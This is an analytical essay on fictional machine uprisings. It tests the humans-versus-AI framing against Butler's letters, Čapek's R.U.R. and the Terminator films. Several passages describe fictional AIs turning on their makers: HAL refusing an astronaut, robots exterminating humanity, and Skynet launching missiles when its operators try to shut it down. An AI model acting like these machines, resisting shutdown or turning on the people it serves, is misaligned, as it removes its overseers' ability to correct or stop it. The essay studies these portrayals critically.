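# Humans versus AI: machine uprisings in fiction and the assumption of two separate species

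## What the framing claims

In the humans-versus-AI framing, humanity and intelligent machines are two opposed camps, and one must win. Its best-known form is the uprising story, in which machines revolt together against the humans they were made to serve. Writers have told that story for more than a century, and journalists now borrow its images when they cover real artificial intelligence (AI).

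James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) opens with a familiar version of this framing. In the ruins of Los Angeles at night in 2029, a tracked machine crushes human skulls and another flies overhead while a few ragged soldiers shoot back. The division is clear without explanation, with all the humans on one side and all the machines on the other, and nobody negotiates. In *Life, but not as we know it*, the media scholar Luke Goode (2018) describes the enemy as a "group mind" descended from Skynet, a computer system that humans built, and as a new "species" or "race" that sets out to exterminate humanity to preserve itself.

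Four assumptions are at work here, and it is easy to swallow them as one:

- Difference in kind: humans and AIs are fundamentally distinct kinds of agent. Skynet began as a human invention, yet nothing in the film treats it as kin to the people it attacks.
- Clear membership: every agent belongs plainly to one camp or the other. A soldier who sees metal under a stranger's skin knows at once where to shoot.
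- Unity: each camp shares interests and acts together. Skynet's machines fight as one army, and the human survivors form one resistance.
- Opposition: the interests of the two camps conflict so deeply that one must defeat the other. Skynet treats human survival as a threat to its own, so no truce is possible.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the next. Humans and honeybees are very different animals, but they are not at war. The American Civil War set two camps of one species against each other. Football teams have clear membership, but their opposition ends with the match. A side can also oppose an enemy without being united, as when Chinese Nationalists and Communists both fought Japan in the Second World War while clashing with each other. A real difference does not guarantee clear membership, since red and orange are different colours with no sharp line between them.

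These assumptions are not fully independent, because if nobody could sort agents into camps at all, there would be no camps to be united or opposed. Otherwise, each assumption needs its own evidence. For example, biologists define species by criteria such as breeding and descent, which software lacks, but showing that AIs are not a species does not show that they are safe.

### Agents, models and running copies

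Film robots are easy to count because each one usually has a single body and a single mind. AI systems of the 2020s are structured differently, and describing them requires a few terms.

An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions. People and foxes are agents, and a chess program is one in a limited sense. Engineers use "AI agent" more narrowly, for an AI system that acts through software tools. It runs a program or searches the web, then uses the result to choose its next step.

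Many AI agents run on a large language model, an AI system that developers first train to predict text, mostly written by humans, and then train further to act as an assistant. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model receives part of a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. The training procedure then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this over a very large body of text. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful.

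The adjustable part of the model is its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) describes AI systems of this type as mostly "an enormous set of inscrutable numbers". He says their makers can read those numbers little better than they can find thoughts by looking inside a brain.

An instance is one running copy of a model, created when a computer loads the model's weights and runs them. The same weights can run as thousands of instances at once, each with its own conversation and task, and an instance has no automatic access to what the others are doing. So the question "how many AIs are there?" can have several correct answers for the same product, such as one set of weights or ten thousand instances. A story about a robot army works without settling which count applies, but the distinction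 matters for real systems. Unity could mean that copies of one model act together or that models from rival companies do, and evidence for the first would not establish the second.

### The uprising among other hopes and fears

Goode calls the uprising the typical plot for stories in which machines begin to outstrip human intelligence, and complains that mainstream science fiction has entrenched a narrow choice in which technology either serves us or enslaves us. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by Britain's national academy of sciences and a Cambridge research centre, traces the same plot from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld*. The report draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, so it is a good guide to which stories people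 in the field recognise, but it doesn't measure how common those stories are.

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They placed the uprising in a wider scheme of four hopes, each with a corresponding fear.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI helps people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity along the way |
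| Ease: machines free people from work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

War between humans and machines appears only in the last row, on dominance and uprising. A person can lose a job or a friend to a machine that has no hostile aim. Dominance means power over other people, and Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* links it to new means of defence and security. The uprising happens when a people's own AI-enabled power turns on them. The story therefore starts with humans who are already divided, since some of them built the weapon to use on others. If humans unite, they do so later, in response to the attack.

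In Cave and Dihal's account, control separates each hope from its fear. A machine that serves people becomes a threat when they lose control of it. A speaker at the Royal Society's workshops similarly presented an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

In a summary of a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal explains why the hopes are unstable. People want machines to do things that require humanlike qualities, but those qualities would give the machines enough autonomy to refuse. Dominance is the easiest example. An army wants a weapon that reacts faster than its officers can, works when the enemy cuts communications and resists attempts to disable it. Each of those features also makes the weapon harder for its owners to stop. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on humans and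 machines being two species or two camps. Its weak point is the step from "could refuse" to "would refuse", because autonomy makes revolt possible but doesn't supply a motive.

The 300 works are also culturally limited. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal describe the scheme as covering English-language Western narratives and warn against assuming that attitudes are the same elsewhere. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a news item on the workshop report, contrasts hyper-aggressive Western figures like the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where machines are more often friends or tools. Its example is Doraemon, a robot cat.

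### Counting the robots

The most useful figures come from *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), which examined 134 science-fiction films and series with at least one robot and found 108 distinct robots. The tally covers popular titles that scored above 5 out of 10 on the film database IMDb, a low threshold for calling them "highly rated". Of the 108 robots, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at an almost human level.

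The usual film robot looks and talks like a person. Much of this comes from the needs of the medium, since a set of weights running in several data centres would be much harder to film. The Royal Society's report points out that screen stories require bodies, that human actors can play humanoid machines, and that writers imagine robots doing human jobs. Humanlike robots suit the humans-versus-AI framing because an enemy with a face and a body is easy to assign to one side.

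In the same study, 49 of the 59 robots in the role of servant or assistant (83%) showed considerable loyalty to their owners and ten broke it, which counts against the view that film robots mostly rebel. The 83% does not apply to all film robots, because the count leaves out those in other roles, including soldiers such as the T-1000 of *Terminator 2*. The *Terminator* series alone supplies six of the study's 108 entries. Most of the films came from the United States and Western Europe, fewer than 6% dated from before 1980, and Saffari and colleagues call the absence of Japanese animation a huge drawback.

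*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper against inflated claims about machine intelligence, cites the study by Saffari and colleagues for a common plot in which humans treat self-aware machines as inferior and the machines then threaten humanity. Saffari and colleagues do call the abuse of robots a common theme and describe rebellion as one response to it. They give no number for either, so the plot summary is less well supported than the counts beside it.

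*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) collected key decisions by AIs and robots from 824 works, mostly fiction but including 95 scientific books, and compared the decisions with what human judges would want. The fictional machines matched human judgement in only 21.2% of cases.

That figure is rough because the scenes come from a language model's memory rather than the original works. In the model's version, for example, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees humans as a threat to itself. The human-labelled part of the dataset is also small, covering just 51 questions.

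The 83% and the 21.2% can both be right. A robot can be loyal to its owner and still do terrible things on his orders, and a search for critical decisions finds the moments when something goes wrong. Neither study counts uprisings. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), refuses to let an astronaut back in, a decision any panel would reject, but it acts alone and not as part of an uprising. The evidence shows that writers have retold the uprising many times and that some of the most recognisable portrayals of intelligent machines are uprisings, but it is still unclear what share of all stories about intelligent machines they make up.

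### Stories that drop an assumption

Stories of loyal machines are older than stories of machine uprisings. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith-god Hephaestus is faithfully served by golden attendants that can think and speak. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* found AI as supporter, companion and sometimes equal partner in recent films, animation, literature and games. Some of these exceptions are useful because they keep only part of the framing.

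Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, portray people and machines as vastly different in kind but members of one society. The machines called Minds are artificial intelligences of almost unlimited power, and they govern the worlds where the Culture's citizens live, as The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* explains. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* describes a civilisation formed from seven or eight humanoid species, so even its biological members are not all of one kind. In *Consider Phlebas*, the Culture's machines and humanoids fight together in a war against another biological species. The New Atlantis essay finds dark places in this utopia, and a reader may well doubt that people governed by machines are free, but this worry about power arises without any war between people and machines.

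In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), human colonists on the Moon revolt against the authorities on Earth, and a self-aware computer helps them plan the revolt. The humans are divided, and the only self-aware machine in the story joins one of their sides instead of forming its own.

*Blade Runner* (1982) undermines the assumption that everyone clearly belongs to one side or the other. Its hero hunts artificial humans, and the director's cut leaves open whether he is one himself. Cyborgs, humans with machine parts, are also hard to classify. Saffari and colleagues found them in 27 of their 134 titles, which is 20%, not the 12% they report. In *Her* (2013), the AIs do form a separate group, but they outgrow the humans who love them and leave without either side having to defeat the other.

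Fiction cannot settle what real machines will do, because writers decide how their machines behave, as Banks did with his benevolent Minds and Cameron with the murderous Skynet. The stories show only that some of the assumptions can hold without the others, and that danger need not depend on them. HAL, for example, kills most of a crew without an army behind it. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, whether or not humans and AIs are separate species or on opposing sides. A perfectly obedient AI could also be a disaster for everyone its owner wanted to dominate. Which of the four assumptions hold for real humans and AI systems is therefore a separate question from whether the danger depends on them, and the answers may differ.

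## Samuel Butler's letters and Karel Čapek's R.U.R.

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Under the name Cellarius, Butler treated machines as a rival race and called on humanity to destroy them all. Two years later he wrote to the same paper, posing as someone else, to explain that Cellarius had been mistaken. This time he treated machines as parts of the human body. Both letters are in his posthumous *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

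Butler had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out in 1859, and had already defended it in *The Press*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, the first person to connect Darwin with technology was perhaps the American botanist Asa Gray. In 1860 Gray explained natural selection by imagining boats that could breed, so that the better designs multiplied and the worse ones died out. Gray used the comparison to explain animals, while Butler later used it to ask what would happen to the people who owned the machines.

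### "Darwin among the Machines"

Butler begins with how quickly machines have developed. He suggests that they all descend from the lever and that in a few ages they have advanced from it to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants have barely changed. Plants arose from the mineral world and animals came after plants, so he counts machines as a further kingdom of nature, the "mechanical kingdom", and thinks his own generation has seen only its early specimens.

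In Darwin's theory, offspring vary slightly, the variants that suit their surroundings survive more often, and their own offspring inherit the difference. In Butler's new kingdom of machines, human use takes the place of natural selection. People keep and copy the devices that serve them and abandon the rest. Butler also finds signs of evolution that a naturalist would look for. He says the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Some machines have useless leftover organs, such as the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which once kept the heat off the table.

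Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Engineers keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, as with the governor that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast. He expects self-regulation to do for machines what intellect did for people. Eventually, he predicts, humans will be the inferior race and will look up to creatures without greed, jealousy or guilt.

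Butler knew from his own flock that a breeder who keeps only the useful sheep gets sheep that suit the breeder. If people select machines for their usefulness, machines should likewise become better servants, so Butler has to explain how they could come to rule. He answers that good servants make their owners dependent. Every day more people spend their lives tending machines, until the machines hold "the real supremacy" without any of them having tried to seize it. This is the best part of the letter because the argument works even if no machine is hostile or conscious.

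Butler's picture of machine rule is surprisingly mild. He expects people to be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably to be better off than in their present wild state, because the machines will need them to stoke the engines, repair them and build new ones. He asks the reader to imagine that every animal in Britain except man died and that foreign trade stopped. People would perish in huge numbers, and machines without people would do as badly or worse. He writes that "our interests are inseparable from theirs, and theirs from ours". He allows one exception. Machinery already helps to make machinery, and if machines ever developed reproductive organs of their own, they would no longer need humans to continue their kind. He thinks that day is very remote.

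Butler adds, deadpan, that meat-eating has made farm animals happier on the whole. Readers may not find this comforting, since a farmer's kindness to a sheep tends to last only as long as the sheep is worth keeping. Nothing he has described would give either side a reason to destroy the other, yet he then announces that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed". He argues that every well-wisher of the human species should destroy every machine, and that any objection that this is impossible proves people are already slaves.

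That last argument makes his position impossible to refute, which is a reason to distrust it. The purpose of the war is also unclear. It can't be self-defence, since he has just promised that the machines will be kind. Humans would live comfortably, so the only harm left is that they would rank below the machines.

### "Lucubratio Ebria"

The second letter appeared in July 1865, after Butler had gone back to England. Its title is Latin for, roughly, "a drunken night's work", and Butler writes as a man who turns prophetic after one glass of hot whisky and water late in the evening. He says that "a previous correspondent" was wrong to "animalise" machines and to expect them to triumph over mankind.

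Butler's new argument begins with the claim that humans, unlike other animals, add limbs to themselves on purpose. In his account, a monkey picked up a stick, and its descendants leaned on sticks until they stood upright, then found that a stick could also serve as a club and a lever. As they handled more things, they noticed more. The bee has a high civilisation but is "poorly off for hands", so it has never added to its body and changes very slowly. Butler calls a human being a "machinate mammal", with an umbrella for wet days, spectacles for weak eyes and a pocket-book to hold his memory (an idea philosophers now explore as the extended mind). He describes a railway train as an enormous foot owned by five hundred people.

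If Butler is right this time, humans and machines are not two camps, and a war on machines would be a war on humanity's own limbs. But a limb does what its owner wants and has no wants of its own. That is true of an umbrella, but less true of what belongs to the finest specimen in the letter, the gentleman who comes with "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman", since the horses can bolt and the coachman can resign. Butler is joking when he counts a servant among his master's limbs, but the example shows a gap in his theory, because calling something a limb doesn't establish that it has no interests of its own or that it will obey.

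Some of the letter is ugly. Although Butler has removed the line between people and machines, he uses machines to rank peoples, judging them by how closely their equipment matches a Victorian Englishman's. He puts Aboriginal Australians and other colonised peoples at the edge of humanity, and describes Chinese civilisation as fixed like that of ants because it had failed to invent. This is also bad history, since he credits the printing press with making his readers what they are, and printing began in China.

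Butler thinks wealth is the most important division, however. He says the principal varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor, whose bodies differ far more than those of the so-called racial types. A rich man in New Zealand can go to England whenever he likes, because he can attach part of a steamship to himself, while a poor man can go only as far as he can afford. Butler calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen", because so many limbs move when they want something. He insists that a man with a thousand horsepower is only more highly organised than a man with one, not better, and he partly withdraws even that.

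Butler's claim is a joke as biology, but it holds up as a remark about power. In 1863 he had compared humans under machine rule to dogs. Now he says that the poor feel towards the rich the "affectionate reverence which a dog feels for man". The masters are now the people who own machines instead of the machines themselves, but everyone else is in much the same position.

### Both views in *Erewhon*

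Butler did not choose between the two accounts. In the same month that "Lucubratio Ebria" came out in Christchurch, a London paper called *The Reasoner* printed his enlarged version of the first letter, as he recalls in a preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The novel's narrator crosses a mountain range into a hidden country where people are horrified by his pocket watch. Centuries earlier, the Erewhonians had destroyed their advanced machines after a professor wrote a treatise against them. Butler quotes the treatise at length in three chapters, "The Book of the Machines".

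Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, sorts the treatise into eight lines of argument that machines are dangerous and one reply. Several of them blur the boundary that the first letter relied on. The professor says an observer of the molten early Earth would have sworn that nothing conscious could come of it, so nobody should now be confident that engines will never become conscious. He also asks who can draw a line, since a hen makes an eggshell inside her body to hold an egg, people make an egg-cup to hold the shell, and both are devices.

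Reproduction had been the great obstacle in 1863. The professor now answers that specialised workshops breed each part of a steam engine and other workshops put the parts together, much as ant colonies leave breeding to a few specialists. *Babbage Meets Darwin* also notes his comparison with flowers that need bees to pollinate them. On this view, machines already have a reproductive system, and human workers are part of it.

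The professor also argues that people already depend on machines to survive. The population has grown because of steam power, so suddenly withdrawing it would leave far more people than the food supply could support, and without any machines "we should become extinct in six weeks". He therefore wants to act before things get worse.

The professor then reports the case for doing nothing. Many Erewhonians expect the change to be so gradual that nobody will mind, and predict no "clashing of desires between man and the machines". They expect the machines to be at war among themselves for ever and to need humans to conduct those wars, so no machine army would form to fight mankind. The professor does not dispute this forecast, but he shrinks from the thought of anything surpassing his race, just as he would lose all self-respect if he learned that even one of his remote ancestors was not human.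 Readers in 1872 who accepted Darwin knew that he had such ancestors. His case for war rests on wounded pride, as the case in the first letter did, but here Butler has the professor admit it.

A second Erewhonian writer replies by repeating the view of machines as limbs. Atmore reads this as a charge that the whole treatise rests on a mistake, because machines have never been separate from humanity. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the writer's own fear that machines might "so equalise men's powers" that weak bodies would survive as easily as strong ones and the human body would waste away.

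In the story, the Erewhonians split into machinists and anti-machinists and fight a civil war that kills half the population. The anti-machinists, who side with the professor, win and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reach by compromise. Humans fight on both sides of this war, which is the only one over machines in these texts by Butler.

It is uncertain how far Butler meant any of this. Some reviewers took the chapters for mockery of Darwin. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied this and said he had been giving an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name. Commentators still disagree about his attitude to Darwin, and Atmore thinks he was less critical than most readers suppose. If the preface is honest, much of the argument deliberately misuses analogy, reasoning that an engine takes in fuel, so it eats,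 so it may one day hope and fear. The claim about dependence doesn't need the analogy, because people who can't feed themselves without steam power are in a weak position whether or not a steam engine is a kind of animal.

### The robots of *R.U.R.*

Unlike Butler's machines, Karel Čapek's robots attack people, though they are not quite machines. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, is set on an island where a factory makes artificial workers. The manager, Harry Domin, tells a visitor that a physiologist known as old Rossum found a substance that behaved like living matter though its chemistry was different. He spent ten years on an artificial man, which lived for three days. Then young Rossum, an engineer, looked for human traits that a worker could do without, such as feeling happy or wanting to play the piano. The factory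 now mixes the material for a thousand robots at a time in a trough, with vats for the livers and brains and a spinning mill for the nerves.

Young Rossum chose to make robots different in kind from humans to save money. Domin says the best worker is "the one that is the cheapest". A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. Domin expects goods to become almost free within ten years, and everybody to live only to perfect himself. Alquist, the company's builder, says that all the workers in the world will be unemployed.

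The visitor is Helena Glory, who has come on behalf of a Humanity League to liberate the robots. In a comic scene, she mistakes Domin's typist, a robot called Sulla, for a human girl, and Domin offers to have Sulla cut open to prove her wrong. Helena makes the opposite mistake when the human managers come in. She takes them for robots, calls them brothers and tells them they must not put up with their treatment.

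Domin marries Helena, and the second act takes place ten years later. By then, American workers have revolted and smashed robots, people have armed the robots against the workers, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. Newspapers report that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and Helena says they were evidently following their commander's orders. Robot infantry have also fired on a crowd in Madrid during a rebellion against the government. In Cave and Dihal's scheme of hopes and fears, this is dominance just before it turns into uprising.

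Women have also stopped having children. Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, thinks that people have become superfluous. The universities petition for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want more. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop, Gall says that no one has the courage, because people find it convenient to have robots do their work. Butler's taunt about acquiescing in bondage has come true before the robots rebel.

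### Why they revolt

The clearest statement comes from Radius, a robot whom Helena has put in charge of the library so he can read everything. He smashes some statues and refuses to work. "You only give orders," he tells her, and he says he doesn't want a master. When Helena offers to put him in charge of other robots, he answers, "I want to be master over people." Gall examines him, pricks his hand with a needle and threatens him with the stamping mill, where the company grinds up defective robots. Radius trembles and his heart races, and Gall doubts that Radius is still a robot.

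To please Helena, who wanted the robots to be more like people, Gall has secretly changed the formula. He altered only a few hundred robots, but the ringleaders of the revolt came from that group. In the third act, the trapped humans argue about who is to blame. Gall confesses, and Helena claims the guilt for herself. Busman, the business manager, objects that a few hundred robots among so many millions can't have caused the revolt. He blames the sheer number of robots, and says the world's demand for them determined it.

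Čapek leaves the argument open, and the two explanations are compatible. Gall's robots have wants, and the ordinary ones have the numbers and weapons that humans gave them. Without either, the robots might have done no more than break a few statues. Some robots were also having fits before Gall changed the formula. In the first act, ten years earlier, the managers mention "Robot's Cramp", in which a robot throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. They call it a fault in the mechanism, but Helena thinks it may be a kind of revolt.

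The manifesto comes from the first robot organisation, which robot workmen, sailors and soldiers have founded at Le Havre. The robots declare man an enemy and an outlaw. They say they are stronger, more intelligent and more highly developed than humans, and that humans live off them as parasites. They order robots everywhere to kill all human beings but preserve the factories, railways, machines, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work. Butler's professor had accused machines of preying on people, and the robots make the same accusation against humans.

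All the robots obey, and Čapek gives a practical reason for their unity. One company makes them all to the same pattern and has for years sold them everywhere, including to nations at war. While Domin still believes that the factory can recover, he plans to make new robots nationalistic by building a separate factory in every country. He expects robots of different colours and languages to hate each other for ever, which would keep humans safe.

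### A revolt of workers or of a species

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, the unpaid labour that serfs owed their lords until the Habsburg state abolished it in 1848. The published synopsis of Čapek's play translates the word as "worker", which is too mild. Kanta Dihal's "Enslaved Minds" (2020), a chapter on artificial intelligence, slavery and revolt, is part of the scholarship that reads machine uprisings as stories about enslaved people. On this reading, the robots are less an alien species than a workforce that its owners have defined as not human.

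Much in the play supports reading the robots as slaves. When Helena says that her town council engaged some robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her: "Robots are bought and sold." Gall gives robots the capacity for pain so that they will stop damaging themselves, which protects the buyer's property but does nothing for the robots. The company diagnoses robots that refuse to work with "Robot's Cramp" and destroys them. Its experts treat refusal as a malfunction, much as the American physician Samuel Cartwright did in 1851 when he invented drapetomania, a mental illness meant to explain why enslaved people ran away.

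The comparison between robots and slaves has a serious limit. Slaveholders lied about the people they owned, who had ordinary human wants and families before and during their enslavement, but Čapek's managers are mostly telling the truth about the early robots. Sulla, asked whether she is afraid of death, says that she cannot tell, and Marius, another robot, would take her to the dissecting room without a qualm. A reader who simply equates robots with slaves therefore comes close to accepting the slaveholders' description of their victims. The comparison still has some force because the robots' cramp suggests that the managers are wrong about some robots and have chosen not to find out.

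The revolt is also strange as a labour revolt. The robots ask for neither wages nor rest, and their manifesto orders them back to work immediately. Radius objects to having a master but wants to become one. In the epilogue, a robot tells Alquist that they learned to kill and dominate from human history, so Radius may have learned his ambition from a library full of his masters' books. The robots also never ally with the human workers whose jobs they took. The workers broke robots, the robots shot workers, and the owners profited from the conflict until the robots attacked them too.

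Alquist's survival is the best test of the two readings. The robots storm the house and kill everyone else in it, but Radius spares the old builder because he works with his hands, as robots do. In a pure war of species Alquist would die too, since he is as human as Domin. On the island, then, the robots sort people by labour. But they have exterminated the rest of mankind, which presumably included other manual workers. Both readings are needed to explain the play. Work explains why the robots hate their owners and why Alquist lives, but only the idea of a rival species explains the scale of the killing and the manifesto's claim that robots are the higher form of life.

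After a public discussion of the play in London with G. B. Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, Čapek complained that critics had paid too much attention to the robots, which were only one of his devices. "I was much more interested in men than in Robots," he wrote in a reply quoted on the Seton Hill University page *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Selver and Playfair's version is labelled a "fantastic melodrama", but the Czech text is subtitled "collective drama", which suits a play in which shareholders, governments and customers all push towards a disaster that none of them wants.

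### Primus and Helena

The robots win, then find that they are dying out. Even the best of them last only about twenty years, and Helena has burned Rossum's manuscript, hoping to end their manufacture. A year after the massacre, the robots order Alquist to rediscover the formula, but he is a builder and can't. According to the synopsis of Čapek's play, they "saved the wrong man" and should have spared the scientist.

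Two of Gall's later robots are left in the laboratory, a young man called Primus and a young woman whom Gall had named Helena after Domin's wife. Gall had thought her a failure, lovely but useless for work. Alquist says he will dissect one of them, and each begs to take the other's place. Sulla would have let herself be cut to pieces in the first act because she had no interest in living, but Primus and Helena each offer to die because they want the other to live. Alquist lets them go as a new Adam and Eve. Čapek doesn't explain how two factory-made robots could have children, so the ending works only as a symbol. Beings of a different substance inherit the human future, with the blessing of Alquist, the last man.

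Set against the four assumptions, the texts come out as follows.

| Text | Difference in kind | Clear membership | Unity | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Darwin among the Machines" | Makes it: machines are a new kingdom of nature | Makes it | Makes it: "the machines" are one race | Makes it in the call for war, after undoing it with inseparable interests |
| "Lucubratio Ebria" | Undoes it: machines are human limbs | Undoes it: five hundred people share one train | Undoes it: rich and poor are the real varieties of human | Undoes it: there is no second camp |
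| "The Book of the Machines" | Carries both views | Undoes it: nobody can draw the line | Undoes it: machines fight machines, and humans fight a civil war | Undoes it: the professor fears losing rank, not a fight |
| *R.U.R.* | Makes it by engineering, undoes it with Primus and Helena | Undoes it with Helena Glory's mistakes and Alquist's survival | Makes it for robots, which one factory built alike, and undoes it for humans | Makes it, at the cost of nearly everyone |

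Only Čapek shows a war between the two camps, and its outcome supports Butler's 1863 argument that machines depend on people to continue their species as long as they cannot reproduce by themselves. In their manifesto, the robots call for saving the factories and mines, but not the people who know how to make robots.

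## The Terminator

Skynet, the computer behind the war in *The Terminator*, never speaks in the film and, unlike Čapek's robots, issues no manifesto. The audience learns its reasons from Kyle Reese, a soldier who travels from 2029 to 1984 to protect Sarah Connor, a waitress. Her son John will lead the human resistance, so Skynet has sent a Terminator, a machine disguised as a man, to kill her before he is born.

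### Reese's account of the war

Reese grew up in the ruins after the war, so he can only tell Sarah what "they say" happened. In the April 1983 draft of the script, reproduced on the site Movie script stuff, he says that a nuclear war destroyed everything and that nobody knew the machines had started it. The military had trusted a new defence computer to run everything, and the computer became intelligent. It then saw everyone as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. The finished film keeps this speech almost unchanged.

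"The other side" is the Soviet Union. Up to that line, Reese is describing a war between human states, one of which owns the computer. By the end of it, the war is between humans and machines, because Skynet now treats all humans as enemies and not just the Soviets. Reese doesn't explain why this changed or mention what the Soviet computers did. The literary scholar Paul Brians (1995), in *Terminator vs. Terminator*, thinks Cameron borrowed the premise from *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), where the American defence computer finds its Soviet counterpart and the two take over together. Cameron's machines are united in a simpler way, since Skynet builds them in its own factories.

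In the camps that Reese describes, the machines treated people much as people had treated each other in the Nazi camps forty years before the film. They rounded up most of the survivors for "orderly disposal," kept some alive to load the bodies, and burned a number into Reese's forearm with a laser.

Cameron was also thinking more about nuclear war than about AI. In the BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he says the film began with a fever dream in Rome in 1981, about a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire. He thought a nuclear exchange was "possible, even likely, given enough time", and felt that everyone who ignored it was delusional. Brians complains that the film treats such a war as inevitable and uses it as an excuse for exciting action. He was angriest at the mostly young crowd at a 1984 screening he attended, who cheered for the Terminator. A critic for the *Village Voice*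 reported the same reaction. Two reports can't show how audiences reacted in general, but they do show that some viewers can side with the machine even when a film puts all of humanity on the other side.

### An infiltrator with human skin

Reese calls the Terminator "part man, part machine", an armoured metal skeleton under living human tissue. The older 600 series had rubber skin, so people spotted them easily. The new ones sweat and have bad breath, so he had to wait until this one moved against Sarah to be sure it was a Terminator.

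The Terminator's flesh makes it hard to recognize as a machine, but every character in the 1984 film is still either a human or a machine. In the last act, a fire burns the flesh away and the skeleton from Cameron's dream walks out. Cameron had originally wanted a nondescript infiltrator and had his friend Lance Henriksen in mind. Then he met Arnold Schwarzenegger, whom he pictured as "a human Panzer tank". Casting Schwarzenegger made the film famous but somewhat weakened the idea that the enemy could be anyone.

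Cameron's early outline of the story, *Terminator* (1982), puts more emphasis on imitation. The Terminator learns to drive by watching an elderly woman, who panics, picks the wrong gear and bumps over a concrete kerb. It then copies everything she did, including driving over the kerb. Later it eats a chocolate bar without removing the wrapper. Reese, the human soldier, is hardly gentler than the machine. When a comrade who travelled back with him arrives impaled on a fire escape, Reese smothers him and continues the mission.

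In the script, Reese distinguishes humans from cyborgs by whether they feel pain. When Sarah bites his hand, he tells her, "Cyborgs don't feel pain. I do." He adds that the Terminator feels no pity, remorse or fear and that nobody can bargain with it. In the sequel, when young John asks another Terminator whether it hurts to be shot, it replies that it senses injuries and that the data "could be called pain".

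### *Terminator 2* and the attempted shutdown

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet sends the T-1000, a machine made of liquid metal, to kill John as a boy. The resistance reprograms a T-800, the same model as the killer in the first film, and the adult John sends it back in time to protect his younger self. In *'Terminator's' Generator* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), Cameron said that a "Terminator is blank morally" and is only as good or bad as whatever programs it. He also called it an extension of people, an idea close to the one in Butler's second letter that machines are human limbs.

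Yet Cameron wanted the T-800 to be more than an extension of the people who use it. He describes the film to The Ringer (2021) as the story of the Tin Man getting his heart, and he told the Los Angeles newspaper that the machine's last decision, to have itself destroyed, is a moral one. If the T-800 is only as good as its programming, the people who reprogrammed it deserve the credit for its sacrifice. If the decision is its own, it has become a third party whose loyalty nobody can guarantee. Syd Field's *James Cameron Terminator 2* admires the closing line, in which Sarah hopes that people can learn the value of human life if a machine can. That line depends on the decision being the machine's own.

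A scene that Cameron cut from the cinema release also bears on whether the machines are united. The T-800 explains that Skynet sets its soldiers' processors to "read-only" when it sends them out alone, so that they can't learn, and Sarah and John open its head to reset the switch. Skynet evidently doesn't trust its machines to share its interests once they can think about those interests.

The T-800 also gives a fuller history of the war than Reese could. A company called Cyberdyne supplies computers that fly American bombers without crews, with perfect results. Congress then funds Skynet, which takes human decisions out of strategic defence in August 1997. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware on 29 August, which some people now mark as "Skynet Day". *Cineplexity*, a National Public Radio (NPR) discussion from September 2026 with Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, includes a clip of the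 T-800 describing what happens next: "In a panic, they try to pull the plug." Skynet launches its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States. Three billion people die, according to the screenplay, which Rhizome quotes.

In this version the humans move first, and Skynet, which has no army yet, wins by exploiting a conflict between humans. Its plan works only because two states have already aimed enough missiles at each other to destroy both. If humanity had been united, Skynet would have had no counterattack to provoke.

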